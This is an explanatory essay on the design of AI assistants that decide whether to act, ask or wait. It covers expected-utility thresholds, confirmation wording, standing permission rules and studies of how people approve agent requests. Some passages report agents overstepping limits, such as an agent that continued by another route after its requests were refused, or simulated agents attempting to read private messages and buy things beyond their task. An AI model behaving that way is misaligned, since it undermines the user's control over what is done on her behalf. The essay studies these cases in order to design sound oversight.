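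Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence before the agent did something hard to reverse. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1992) suggest that a user might also let the agent act unchecked only when the meeting is far enough away. To help users choose thresholds, Maes and Kozierok plotted an agent's past predictions by confidence and marked which were right, so that a user could set the do-it threshold above most of the wrong ones. They expected real people to be less consistent than the simulated users behind the plot.

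The agents' confidence was not a probability. They calculated it as

Confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × *n*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of past situations the agent considers, and *n*₁ is how many of them are close matches in which the user took the predicted action. The nearest of those is at distance *d*₁. The nearest case in which the user took any other action is at distance *d*₂, and *n*₂ is 1 if any such case is a close match and 0 otherwise. *n* is *n*₁ + *n*₂. Suppose the woman declined four of the five most similar invitations, the nearest at distance 0.8, and accepted the fifth, at distance 1. The confidence is 0.8. If the nearest declined invitation had been at distance 0.4, the confidence would have been 0.9, although she would still have declined four out of five. A user therefore had to learn from experience how often the agent was right at each confidence level.

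In *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, Fleming and Cohen (1998) point out that these agents handle ambiguous cases badly. Suppose a user files David Fleming's messages in one folder and messages about a hockey pool in another, and then Fleming sends a message about the hockey pool. The two folders get nearly equal scores, 2.272 and 2.201, so the agent has little confidence in either and probably does nothing. But a question would be especially useful here, because the user could answer it with one click. Fleming and Cohen therefore add a "bother" threshold. Their agent calculates a value from how close the scores are, how important the actions are, and how often it has interrupted the user recently. If the value is above the threshold, the agent asks at once. Otherwise it saves the question in an on-screen box that the user can open at any time.

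### LookOut

In a 1995 Wired interview quoted by Elon University, Maes advised designers to adjust an agent's autonomy to how serious a mistake would be. Horvitz used LookOut, his scheduling add-on for Microsoft Outlook, to show how to calculate this adjustment.

When a user opened an email, LookOut read its header, subject and text and estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or make an appointment. It used a support vector machine, a program that learns from examples to sort items into two groups. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut also kept learning from each user. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it saved that message as another relevant example.

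At a low probability, LookOut did nothing, and at a medium one, it asked whether the user wanted help. At a high probability, it worked out the date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The user could still edit the entry and decide whether to save it.

LookOut used a separate model to decide when to step in. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before they turned to scheduling, and found that the time increased with the message's length but levelled off for very long ones. LookOut used this pattern to hold back its offer until the user had probably finished reading. It could also learn one person's timing, or wait for a fixed period that the user chose.

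### Calculating the action threshold

There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the assistant either takes it or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a value, or *utility*. Let *B* be the benefit of acting rather than doing nothing when the user wants the action, and let *C* be the cost of acting rather than doing nothing when she doesn't. If *p* is the goal probability, acting is better on average when

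*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The two sides are equal at the action threshold:

*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*. It is 50% if a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, and 90% if the harm is nine times the good. In the earlier example, a right decline saved five minutes and a wrong one lost an hour, so the threshold was 60/65, or about 92%. Declining at a goal probability of 90% fell below it and therefore still lost the woman time.

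*The threshold model revisited* explains that doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

The threshold also changes with the user's circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted offer does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

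### Adding a question

Suppose the woman has told her assistant that it may withdraw her from a meeting when it judges she would want that. For illustration, doing nothing about the Thursday review scores 0, declining it rightly scores +20, and declining it wrongly scores −180. If the assistant can only decline or do nothing, it should decline when the probability that she would want it to is above 180/200, or 90%.

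Now let it ask. Reading and answering a question costs her 2 points. If she wants the decline, she says yes and the result is 20 − 2, or +18. If she doesn't, she says no and has lost only the 2 points. The expected scores are:

Decline at once: 20*p* − 180(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 180

Ask: 18*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 2

Asking is better than doing nothing when 20*p* − 2 is above 0, which means *p* is above 0.10. Declining at once is better than asking when 200*p* − 180 is above 20*p* − 2, which means *p* is above 178/180, or about 0.989. The assistant should ask when *p* is between those two thresholds.

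| Goal probability | Do nothing | Ask | Decline at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −1 | −170 | Do nothing |
| 15% | 0 | 1 | −150 | Ask |
| 63% | 0 | 10.6 | −54 | Ask |
| 90% | 0 | 16 | 0 | Ask |
| 99% | 0 | 17.8 | 18 | Decline at once |

If *q* is the burden of a question, the assistant should ask when *p* is between *q*/*B* and 1 − *q*/*C*, and act without asking when *p* is higher. The benefit *B* does not appear in the upper threshold because, if the woman wants the decline, she gets it whether or not the assistant asks. Not asking saves her only the burden of the question and risks the full harm of a mistake, *C*.

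*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same upper threshold for language models that can either act on a prediction or pass the decision to a person. The paper has no lower threshold because it doesn't include the option of doing nothing. Medicine has both thresholds, as in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, where the doctor can rule out the disease, test for it, or treat it.

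### Using the wrong probability

The most common mistake is to use the behaviour forecast as the goal probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the woman will miss the review and, if she does, a 70% chance that she would want the assistant to decline for her. If she would never want to decline a meeting she was going to attend, the goal probability is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so the assistant should ask.

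An assistant that used 90% instead would also ask, because both numbers are between the thresholds. But if the forecast rises to 99%, an assistant that makes the mistake declines without asking and expects to score 18. The goal probability is 0.99 × 0.7, or about 69%, so declining loses 41 points on average, while asking would have gained 12. Improving the forecast makes the assistant's decision worse because it takes the assistant past the upper threshold while the woman's wishes are still uncertain.

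The early agents mostly avoided this problem because they predicted the same action that they offered to take. LookOut learned from messages after which users opened the calendar themselves, then offered to open it for them. Kozierok and Maes's agent learned from invitations that its user had accepted or declined, and predicted the next reply. Someone who keeps pressing "decline" probably wants to decline, but people may keep missing meetings they want to attend. A designer who applies the do-it threshold to an attendance forecast therefore can't assume that the person wants the predicted outcome. It would be better to train the assistant on the occasions when the woman herself withdrew from a meeting.

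Her instructions can also bring the two probabilities closer together. If she has said "turn down the meetings I'm not going to make", the 70% might rise to 95%, leaving 5% for cases she didn't think of. With a forecast of 90%, the goal probability would then be about 86%.

### What a question costs

If the woman is in the middle of something difficult, the penalty for asking her a question might be 10 points instead of 2. Asking then scores 20*p* − 10, so the assistant should ask when *p* is between 0.50 and 0.944. The larger penalty raises the lower threshold and lowers the upper one. At a penalty of 18 points, the two thresholds meet at 0.90 and asking is never worthwhile.

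For a user who complains about too many questions, the assistant will now leave more meetings alone when the goal probability is low, as she may expect. She may be surprised that at 95% it will now decline without asking, and one in twenty of those declines will be wrong. If she would rather it left those meetings alone too, the designer needs to ask her about wrong declines as well as interruptions.

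A limit on the number of questions has a similar effect. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents with an interruption budget and penalizes demanding or poorly justified questions more than others. If the woman allows three questions a day and her assistant has ten, it should ask the three whose answers would most improve its decisions. With the figures above, a question is worth 18 points at a goal probability of 90% but only 3 at 15%, before subtracting a penalty for asking.

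*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that considers the possible answers to a question, works out what it would do after each one, and asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the penalty for asking. One test mixed guessing an animal, where a right answer was worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed level treats the two alike, though a wrong diagnosis loses ten times as much. Across four tasks and several penalties for asking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. Dong and colleagues describe it as free of tuning, but they had already set the value of a right answer and the penalty for asking, and someone would have to set both for a real assistant.

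The calculation assumes that the woman always answers correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whatever she wants. If she doesn't want to withdraw, there is a 5% chance that she says yes by mistake and loses 180 points. Asking then scores 28*p* − 11 on average, and the lower threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.39. At a goal probability of 15%, the assistant should now leave the meeting alone instead of asking. Asking would lead to an unwanted decline only about 4% of the time, but those mistakes would lose 7.65 points on average, while the declines she does want would gain only 2.85.

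### Waiting for more evidence

An assistant that does nothing on Monday can still ask on Wednesday. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes whatever the assistant may learn and do later in the value of staying silent.

Suppose the goal probability is 63% on Monday, and there is a 30% chance that the client will cancel the woman's 2 pm call by Wednesday. If he cancels, she can get to the review and the goal probability falls to 5%, so the assistant needn't ask. If he doesn't, it rises to about 88%. Asking on Monday is worth 10.6 points. Waiting until Wednesday, and asking only if the call is still on, is worth 10.9 because it sometimes saves a question. But waiting gives the organiser less time to adjust his plans. If that reduces the value of a decline from 20 points to 15, waiting is worth only 7.8, and the assistant should ask on Monday.

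### Actions that can be undone, and smaller ones

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that two tasks equally likely to fail may need different treatment, because one failure may be much easier to recover from. Suppose the assistant puts the decline in the woman's outbox, tells her, and sends it that evening unless she cancels it. A right decline is now worth 19 points, because the organiser hears a few hours later. A wrong one loses only 6, for the trouble of reading the notice and cancelling. The delayed decline therefore scores 25*p* − 6. With a question still deducting 2 points, the delayed decline is better than asking when *p* is above 0.80, whereas an immediate decline is better only when *p* is above 0.989.

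The lower threshold depends on her seeing the notice. If she misses one in ten notices, a wrong decline costs an average of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 180, or 23.4 points, and the threshold rises to about 0.96. Designers shouldn't assume that an undo button makes an action reversible. She can accept the invitation again after a decline goes out, but by then the organiser may have given her slot to someone else.

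*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a simpler rule, which is to always get approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or buying something, and generally not for reversible ones, such as searching the web. This rule agrees with the calculation in most cases, since the upper threshold is close to 100% for an irreversible action that would do serious harm if it were a mistake. The rule is too strict for a trivial email that the user would certainly want sent, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

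An assistant can also do less than the full task. When LookOut couldn't identify a meeting's date and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest. Horvitz recommended that a program prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when it is uncertain.

For the Thursday review, the assistant could write a message declining and leave it in the woman's drafts folder without telling her. Suppose this gains only 12 points if she wants to withdraw, because she may not find the draft, and loses half a point if she doesn't, because she has to delete it. The expected score is then 12.5*p* − 0.5, where *p* is the probability that she wants to withdraw. Leaving a draft is the best choice when *p* is between 0.04 and 0.20. Above that, the assistant should ask.

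Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If each option's value changes linearly with the goal probability, the best choice can change only where two options' lines cross, and only if no third option is better there. They also warn against assuming that asking, assisting and acting are three steps on one scale. In this example, leaving a draft completes more of the task than asking, yet it comes before asking because an unwanted quiet draft burdens her less than a question.

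### When the probabilities are wrong

An overconfident assistant acts too early. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that overstating every probability by a fixed amount lowers the effective threshold by the same amount. If the assistant puts the goal probability at 99% when it is really 90%, it declines at once, which is worth 0 on average, when asking would have been worth 16. If it estimates 63% when the true probability is 54%, the error does no harm, because it should ask at either probability.

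The way a designer chooses training examples can cause errors. Half of LookOut's original examples were about scheduling, but suppose that only one in ten of a user's messages is. If the program ignores this difference and gives a message a 90% chance of being about scheduling, the true chance is only about 50%. A 90% chance means odds of nine to one in a balanced set, but other messages outnumber scheduling messages nine to one in the inbox, so the true odds are even. LookOut could correct for this as it learned from the user's own mail.

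An upper threshold of 98.9% is also hard to justify from experience. It allows the assistant about one mistake in ninety cases. To be 95% sure that the assistant is at least that accurate, a designer would need to see about 270 cases without a mistake, and few people withdraw from that many meetings in a year. When wrongly declining a meeting would have serious consequences, the assistant should therefore nearly always ask, even if its estimated probability is very high.

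Language models may not apply a sensible threshold even when they have a good estimate of the probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of hotel bookings, loan applications, film ratings and comments on Wikipedia. They told each model how accurate a simple predictor had been on similar cases, had it make its own prediction, and asked it whether to act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. From the answers, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. For two models it was above 100%, so they tended to hand over most cases even when the predictor was very accurate. In a separate comparison without the accuracy figures, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case.

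The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as handing over, which makes the right threshold for acting 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of right choices rose from 65% to 76% with this information, and to 87% when it also had more time to reason. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, improved from 62% to 79%, but only with both the information and the extra time. After training on examples with the multiplication written out, Qwen was right in essentially every case, including on film ratings, which were not in the training examples. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

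Newer models may do better without special training. Either way, a designer can have the model estimate the probability and use a few lines of code to compare it with the thresholds.

### Who should choose the values

LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Letting users choose makes sense because the consequences fall mostly on them and they differ in what they will accept. Schiaffino and Amandi (2004), in *User–interface agent interaction*, surveyed 42 people, many of whom had used the researchers' own agents. About half would accept warnings and suggestions but not actions on their behalf, and 22% would accept all three. When asked when an agent might act alone, 45% said they would have to know exactly what it was going to do, and 4% would never allow it. The survey is old and small, but no single default would have suited all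 of these people.

Most people can't say whether they want a threshold of 95% or 99%, so the designer can instead ask the woman how many needless questions she would put up with to avoid one wrong decline. If she says ninety, a question is one-ninetieth as bad as a mistake, and the upper threshold is 1 − 1/90, or 98.9%. The designer can also ask how many questions she would answer to get one meeting declined for her. If she says ten, the lower threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Her answers will be rough, so the assistant should show her a few past cases and what it would have done in each.

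More elaborate systems still require these choices. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that predicts each option's chance of success, the number of interactions it will take and its risk of a critical error. The controller combines the three with a utility function that its designers fixed in advance. If a company penalizes questions too heavily, perhaps because it wants its product to seem effortless, the controller will more often act without asking, and users may not know why. The company should at least show users the ratio it has chosen and let them change it.

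### Costs to other people

The figures so far count only the effects on the woman. If she misses the review without warning, the organiser and everyone else in the room wait for her. Suppose they lose 70 points in total. With a 90% chance that she will be absent, doing nothing now scores −63. Declining still scores −54, so an assistant with only those two options would withdraw her from the meeting, despite a 37% chance that she doesn't want it to. Asking scores about −8, because she may agree to the decline, and if she refuses there is still a 27% chance that she will not turn up.

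Counting other people's losses therefore gives the assistant a much stronger reason to speak to her. But it also makes declining the meeting without asking her look better than staying silent, even though the assistant works for her, not for the organiser. A designer could count these losses when the assistant decides whether to ask and how urgently, but leave them out when it decides whether to act alone. Otherwise, the losses from a large enough meeting could outweigh almost any doubt about what she wants.

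Her promise to present her colleague's figures raises a further difficulty. If the assistant subtracts 50 points for his disappointment, any benefit to her worth 51 points is enough to outweigh it. A consequentialist may accept that, provided the points reflect everything that matters. On Scanlon's view, she isn't entitled to give up the promise in exchange for a larger benefit, and a penalty of 500 points would still let a large enough benefit outweigh it. Tang and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for severe harms, which is to rule out any action that is too likely to cause a loss above a chosen size, whatever its average value. For example, an assistant could refuse to withdraw her from a meeting if doing so had more than a 1% chance of leaving a colleague without a speaker.

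### Actions that need permission at any probability

Suppose the woman has told the assistant never to decline a meeting without asking her. At a goal probability of 99.5%, declining at once scores 19 and asking scores 17.9, so by this calculation the assistant should break her rule. Many people would object that the probability is irrelevant because she has kept the decision for herself.

A defender of expected value can answer that the calculation leaves out the loss of her trust. Breaking her rule damages that trust even if the assistant has guessed correctly, as Oh and colleagues found. Let *T* be the value of the lost trust. Declining without permission then scores 200*p* − 180 − *T*. Even if the assistant is certain that she wants to withdraw, it gets 20 − *T* from declining and 18 from asking. If *T* is more than 2, asking is better at every probability.

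This reply works as long as a question is only a small burden on the woman. If she is busy and the burden of a question is 10, *T* has to be more than 10 to give the same result. If the assistant can't reach her at all, a large enough benefit will outweigh any fixed value of *T*. Her rule would then be weakest when she can't object, which is probably not what she meant by "never".

Tang and colleagues conclude that permission has to limit which options the assistant may consider, because a penalty for acting without permission can always be outweighed. Their design keeps a separate record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change this record. If the woman accepts five suggested declines in a row, the assistant may raise its estimate that she will accept a sixth, but it does not gain permission to send one without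 asking. It can still request that permission. The thresholds apply only to the options that permission leaves open.

A fixed limit can lead to silly results. If the organiser cancels the review but leaves the entry in the calendar, the assistant still has to ask her before declining it. But when she can answer, the rule burdens her with no more than a question, which counts as 2 points in this example. It does serious harm only when the decision is urgent and she can't be reached.

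## Designing the confirmation

The thresholds for asking assume that the woman reads each question and nearly always answers it correctly. Whether she does depends a good deal on the confirmation's design. The designer also has to decide which questions the assistant should ask her, because it can find some answers on its own.

### Asking the person or checking the facts

Suppose an airline passenger tells an agent to move her to a later flight. The agent can look up her ticket number, so asking her for it wastes her time. But only she knows what she means by "later", and an agent that guesses may book the wrong flight. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce PROUR, a method for deciding whether an agent should ask the user, check the facts or act.

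PROUR has a language model write down several interpretations of what the user wants, five in the main tests. For each interpretation, it estimates how likely each possible next action is to be the right one. It then measures uncertainty with *entropy*, which is zero when one action is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely (using natural logarithms):

Uncertainty about the goal = entropy of the averaged estimates − average entropy within each interpretation

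Uncertainty about the facts = average entropy within each interpretation

Suppose the woman tells her assistant to sort out Thursday's clash, and it considers two interpretations. If she wants to be at the review, it should ask the client to finish early. If she would rather stay on the call, it should withdraw her from the review. Each interpretation leads to one clear action, so the uncertainty about the facts is zero and the uncertainty about the goal is 0.69, and the assistant should ask her. Now suppose she clearly wants to attend the review, but the client may already have cancelled the call. The assistant doesn't know whether to write to him or do nothing. The uncertainty about the goal is zero and the uncertainty about the facts is 0.69, so it should check the calendar.

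If the uncertainty about the goal is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user. If it isn't, but the uncertainty about the facts is above 0.20, PROUR checks the facts. Otherwise it acts. It deals with the goal first because the user's answer may determine which facts matter.

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, PROUR completed 28.2% of tasks on average across the two businesses, compared with 17.4% for the same model alone and 23.6% for the best earlier method. PROUR also took 21.3 steps instead of the model's usual 28.9. A version that could only ask the user completed 25.2% of tasks, and one that could only check facts completed 22.9%. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised the success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

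Most of that benefit seems to come from having both options. When the researchers simply told Qwen to choose between asking, checking and acting, it completed 25.8% of the 165 tasks, only about five fewer than PROUR. In their analysis of 19,022 steps from such tasks, 89% of the missing information was about the world and 11% about the user. A calendar assistant may face a different mix. It can look up most facts about Thursday, but not whether the woman would rather be at the review.

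Before writing to her, the assistant should still check that the call is going ahead, that the review hasn't moved and that nobody else has agreed to present the figures. If the organiser has cancelled the review, the assistant may have nothing left to ask. But checking facts can only replace a question meant to gather information, not an approval she has told the assistant to get. Li and colleagues also treat a confirmation that company policy requires as part of carrying out the action, separate from PROUR's questions.

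### What to ask about

A question should describe what will happen if the person says yes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files, and finds that user review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent had asked, but its question showed a command instead of the command's effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the script could contain anything. For the same reason, an assistant should ask the woman whether to tell the organiser she isn't coming, instead of asking her to approve "update event response".

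The question should also say whether she can undo the result. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents and surveyed another 115. Participants worried less about deleting something they could restore than about making a change they couldn't reverse, and the paper recommends that requests show whether an action is reversible. The assistant shouldn't describe declining as reversible, since the organiser may give her slot to someone else.

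A refusal can be ambiguous too. One of the practitioners refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had tried to set. If the woman refuses to let her assistant decline the review, it might treat her refusal as covering only the decline and ask a colleague to take her place. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users reject either a single action or a whole approach. The assistant could offer "don't decline" and "leave this meeting alone" as separate answers.

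### When to ask

If a task has many steps, an assistant that asks for approval only at the end may have built most of its work on an early mistake. If it asks after every step, the person might as well do the task herself. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed eight people supervising agents. They usually confirmed or rejected the result and, if they rejected it, looked for the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. The researchers then built a model that places checks where they should minimise total time. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and the checks reduced task time by 13.5%.

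The best number of checks depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Suppose an assistant arranges a trip in ten steps of three minutes each, and a check takes one minute. After a mistake, it has to redo every step from the mistaken one to the next check, and it always gets the repeated steps right. The table shows the average time spent on checking and rework.

| When the person checks | 5% chance of a mistake at each step | 1% chance of a mistake at each step |
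|---|---|---|
| At the end | 8.1 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Halfway and at the end | 6.2 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| After every step | 11.5 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

The halfway check saves time with the less reliable assistant but wastes it with the more reliable one. The agents that Zhou and colleagues had in mind failed most long tasks, so a designer using a better model should recalculate the schedule. The calculation also assumes that the assistant can redo any step. The assistant should ask before any step it can't undo, such as paying for the flights, even if no check is scheduled at that point.

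Declining a meeting takes only one step, so the assistant has to choose when to ask. In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) train agents to suggest actions during conversations, and treat the right moment as a range because several moments may be equally good. For the Thursday review, the range begins when the assistant has checked the facts and ends when the organiser can no longer adjust his plans. The assistant can wait for a gap in the woman's day within that range. Tuesday after lunch would probably do, but 2:55 on Thursday, while she is talking to the client, would be too late.

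### Approval without reading

People approve many requests without reading them properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

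Anthropic published these results to support its decision to let the automated check replace most requests for approval. The testers were also working in a test environment, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

People describe their own behavior more favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

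Asking can be worse than doing nothing if the person approves questions without reading them. Suppose the woman approves half of her assistant's questions without reading them and answers the rest correctly. With the earlier scores of +20 for a right decline, −180 for a wrong one and −2 for a question, asking is worth 110*p* − 92 on average, where *p* is the goal probability. The assistant should then ask only if *p* is above 84%, instead of the 10% that applies when she reads every question. At 63%, asking loses about 23 points on average, because too many of her approvals lead to declines she doesn't want.

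A designer could try to hold her attention by asking less often and by making important questions look different from routine ones. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans give people more to disagree with, though they may also be wrong more often.

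### Two wordings for the Thursday review

The assistant could send the woman a short question:

> Decline Thursday's project review? Yes / No

Or it could show her why it is asking and what else it could do:

> You accepted Thursday's 3 pm project review, and your colleague expects you to present his figures. Your 2 pm client call has run past three in eight of the last ten weeks, and you missed nine of the last ten reviews. I can ask the client to finish by 2:50, ask the organiser for a later start, or tell your colleague you can't come, in which case he may give your slot to someone else. I'll leave everything as it is unless you choose one.

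The short question takes a couple of seconds to read, but the assistant may learn very little from her answer. A "no" could mean she wants to attend but the call will make her late, as on 50 of the 100 Thursdays imagined earlier. It could also mean she would rather tell the organiser herself, or that she will get there without help. The assistant can't tell these cases apart, so it does nothing about the overrunning call. The longer message offers her a remedy on those 50 Thursdays.

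A "yes" to the short question isn't very informative either. She may have forgotten that she promised to present the figures, or she may just be clearing notifications. The question also mentions only one action, so she could take it as a recommendation. The longer message reminds her of the promise and lists declining last, after two ways of keeping it. That order favours the commitment, which seems reasonable because she made it and hasn't withdrawn it.

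The longer message takes about fifteen seconds to read, and she would soon start skimming if she got one for every invitation. For an optional talk with two hundred guests, the short question is enough, since nobody is relying on her and a mistake does little harm. The assistant should use the longer message when she has promised something, when it can offer a real alternative, or when a wrong decline would be hard to repair. None of the studies described here compared these two wordings, so a designer should test them with users before settling on either.

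### Telling someone that she will probably fail

The longer message tells the woman that she usually misses the review. She may find this useful, because people don't keep count of their own absences. It would also be odd for her assistant to act on information about her while keeping it from her.

She may also find it insulting. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguishes between treating someone as a fellow participant in a relationship and taking an "objective attitude" toward them, as something to be managed or trained. "There is a 90% chance that you will miss this" sounds like the objective attitude. It implies that her record settles whether she will attend, but from her point of view she still has to decide whether to leave the call. A friend with the same evidence in mind could ask about that decision: "Will you be able to get away from that call?"

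Telling her the forecast could also change what she does. If she hears that she will almost certainly miss the review, she may stop preparing for it or feel that she has already been excused. Another person in her position might attend just to prove the assistant wrong. The 90% describes what happens when nobody mentions the forecast, so neither reaction would show that it was badly made. Once the assistant tells her, it needs a new estimate, and it has no record to base one on.

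The assistant should probably give her the facts behind the forecast and leave out the percentage. If it says "Your 2 pm call has run past three in eight of the last ten weeks", she can do something about the cause or correct the forecast, for example by pointing out that the client has a new manager who finishes on time. She has nothing to correct if it only says "You will probably miss this". If the cause is her own habit, the assistant should still be honest about it, as with Professor Procrastinate's four undelivered reviews. If she asks for the probability, it should tell her.

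Attaching a plan also helps. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans that specify when, where and how to act. People who made such plans were more likely to reach their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. Given her bad record, the woman might plan to say she has to leave if the call is still going at 2:50, and the assistant could remind her at 2:48.

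The assistant should raise the pattern once and then drop it unless something changes. She would learn nothing new from hearing every Wednesday that she is unreliable, and she might reasonably turn the messages off.

### Standing rules and repeated questions

If the woman has the same clash every week, she may not want the assistant to ask about it each time. She could instead set a *standing rule*, which permits or prohibits a whole class of actions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people who write such rules control an agent better than people who approve its actions one at a time.

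The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, from clearing the inbox to arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The remaining 35 participants set four rules before the day began, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as looking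 up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those with automated review. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

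The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and ten were "do it automatically". The group faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the automatic rules let 15 through. The assistant asked about the other 199, and participants approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

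| Overreach action | Approved when every action needed approval | Approved under automated review | Approved when the person's rule was "ask me first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
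| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column excludes people who had already ruled an action out, which makes its approval rates look higher. But that can't explain the whole result, because 60% of the overreach actions went ahead even when all the rule-writers are counted, against 40% when people were asked to approve each action. Fatigue is also unlikely to explain it, because the rule-writers answered about 11 questions each and the people asked to approve each action answered 18. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had dealt with the risks, but the experiment can't test that.

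Approving an action can be reasonable. Calling the airport stops being overreach once the person authorises it, and most people in every group did. Approvals that contradict what people said earlier are more worrying. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, the assistant later asked someone who had answered "never" about that kind of action, because their rule said "ask me first". In 24 of those cases, the person approved it. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider, but a safeguard that depends on people's answers is weak if a prompt changes so many of them.

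A confirmation therefore protects the principal only if she is willing to refuse. It also gives the assistant a chance to get approval for something she would never have asked for. An assistant booking a ride to the airport has no reason to ask whether it may read her private messages, and the safest design would stop it from asking. If the woman has ruled out declining project reviews, her assistant shouldn't keep offering to decline them in case she eventually says yes.

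The experiment has several limits. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and one simulated day can't show how people would revise their rules over months. The groups differed in more than one way, so the result applies to each design as a whole. Yan also recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group, which weakens the random assignment, although the difference was slightly larger among the first hundred submissions. The four categories were also very broad. Someone who chose "never" for spending money would have lost the ride to the airport, so "ask me first" was a sensible choice. For private information, "never" would have been the better choice, because it would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones. But participants couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask me first" there too.

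### Making one answer serve later cases

Narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a rule for that person and keep asking about everyone else. The user would have to confirm the rule, because repeated approval may reflect hurry or fatigue. For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference.

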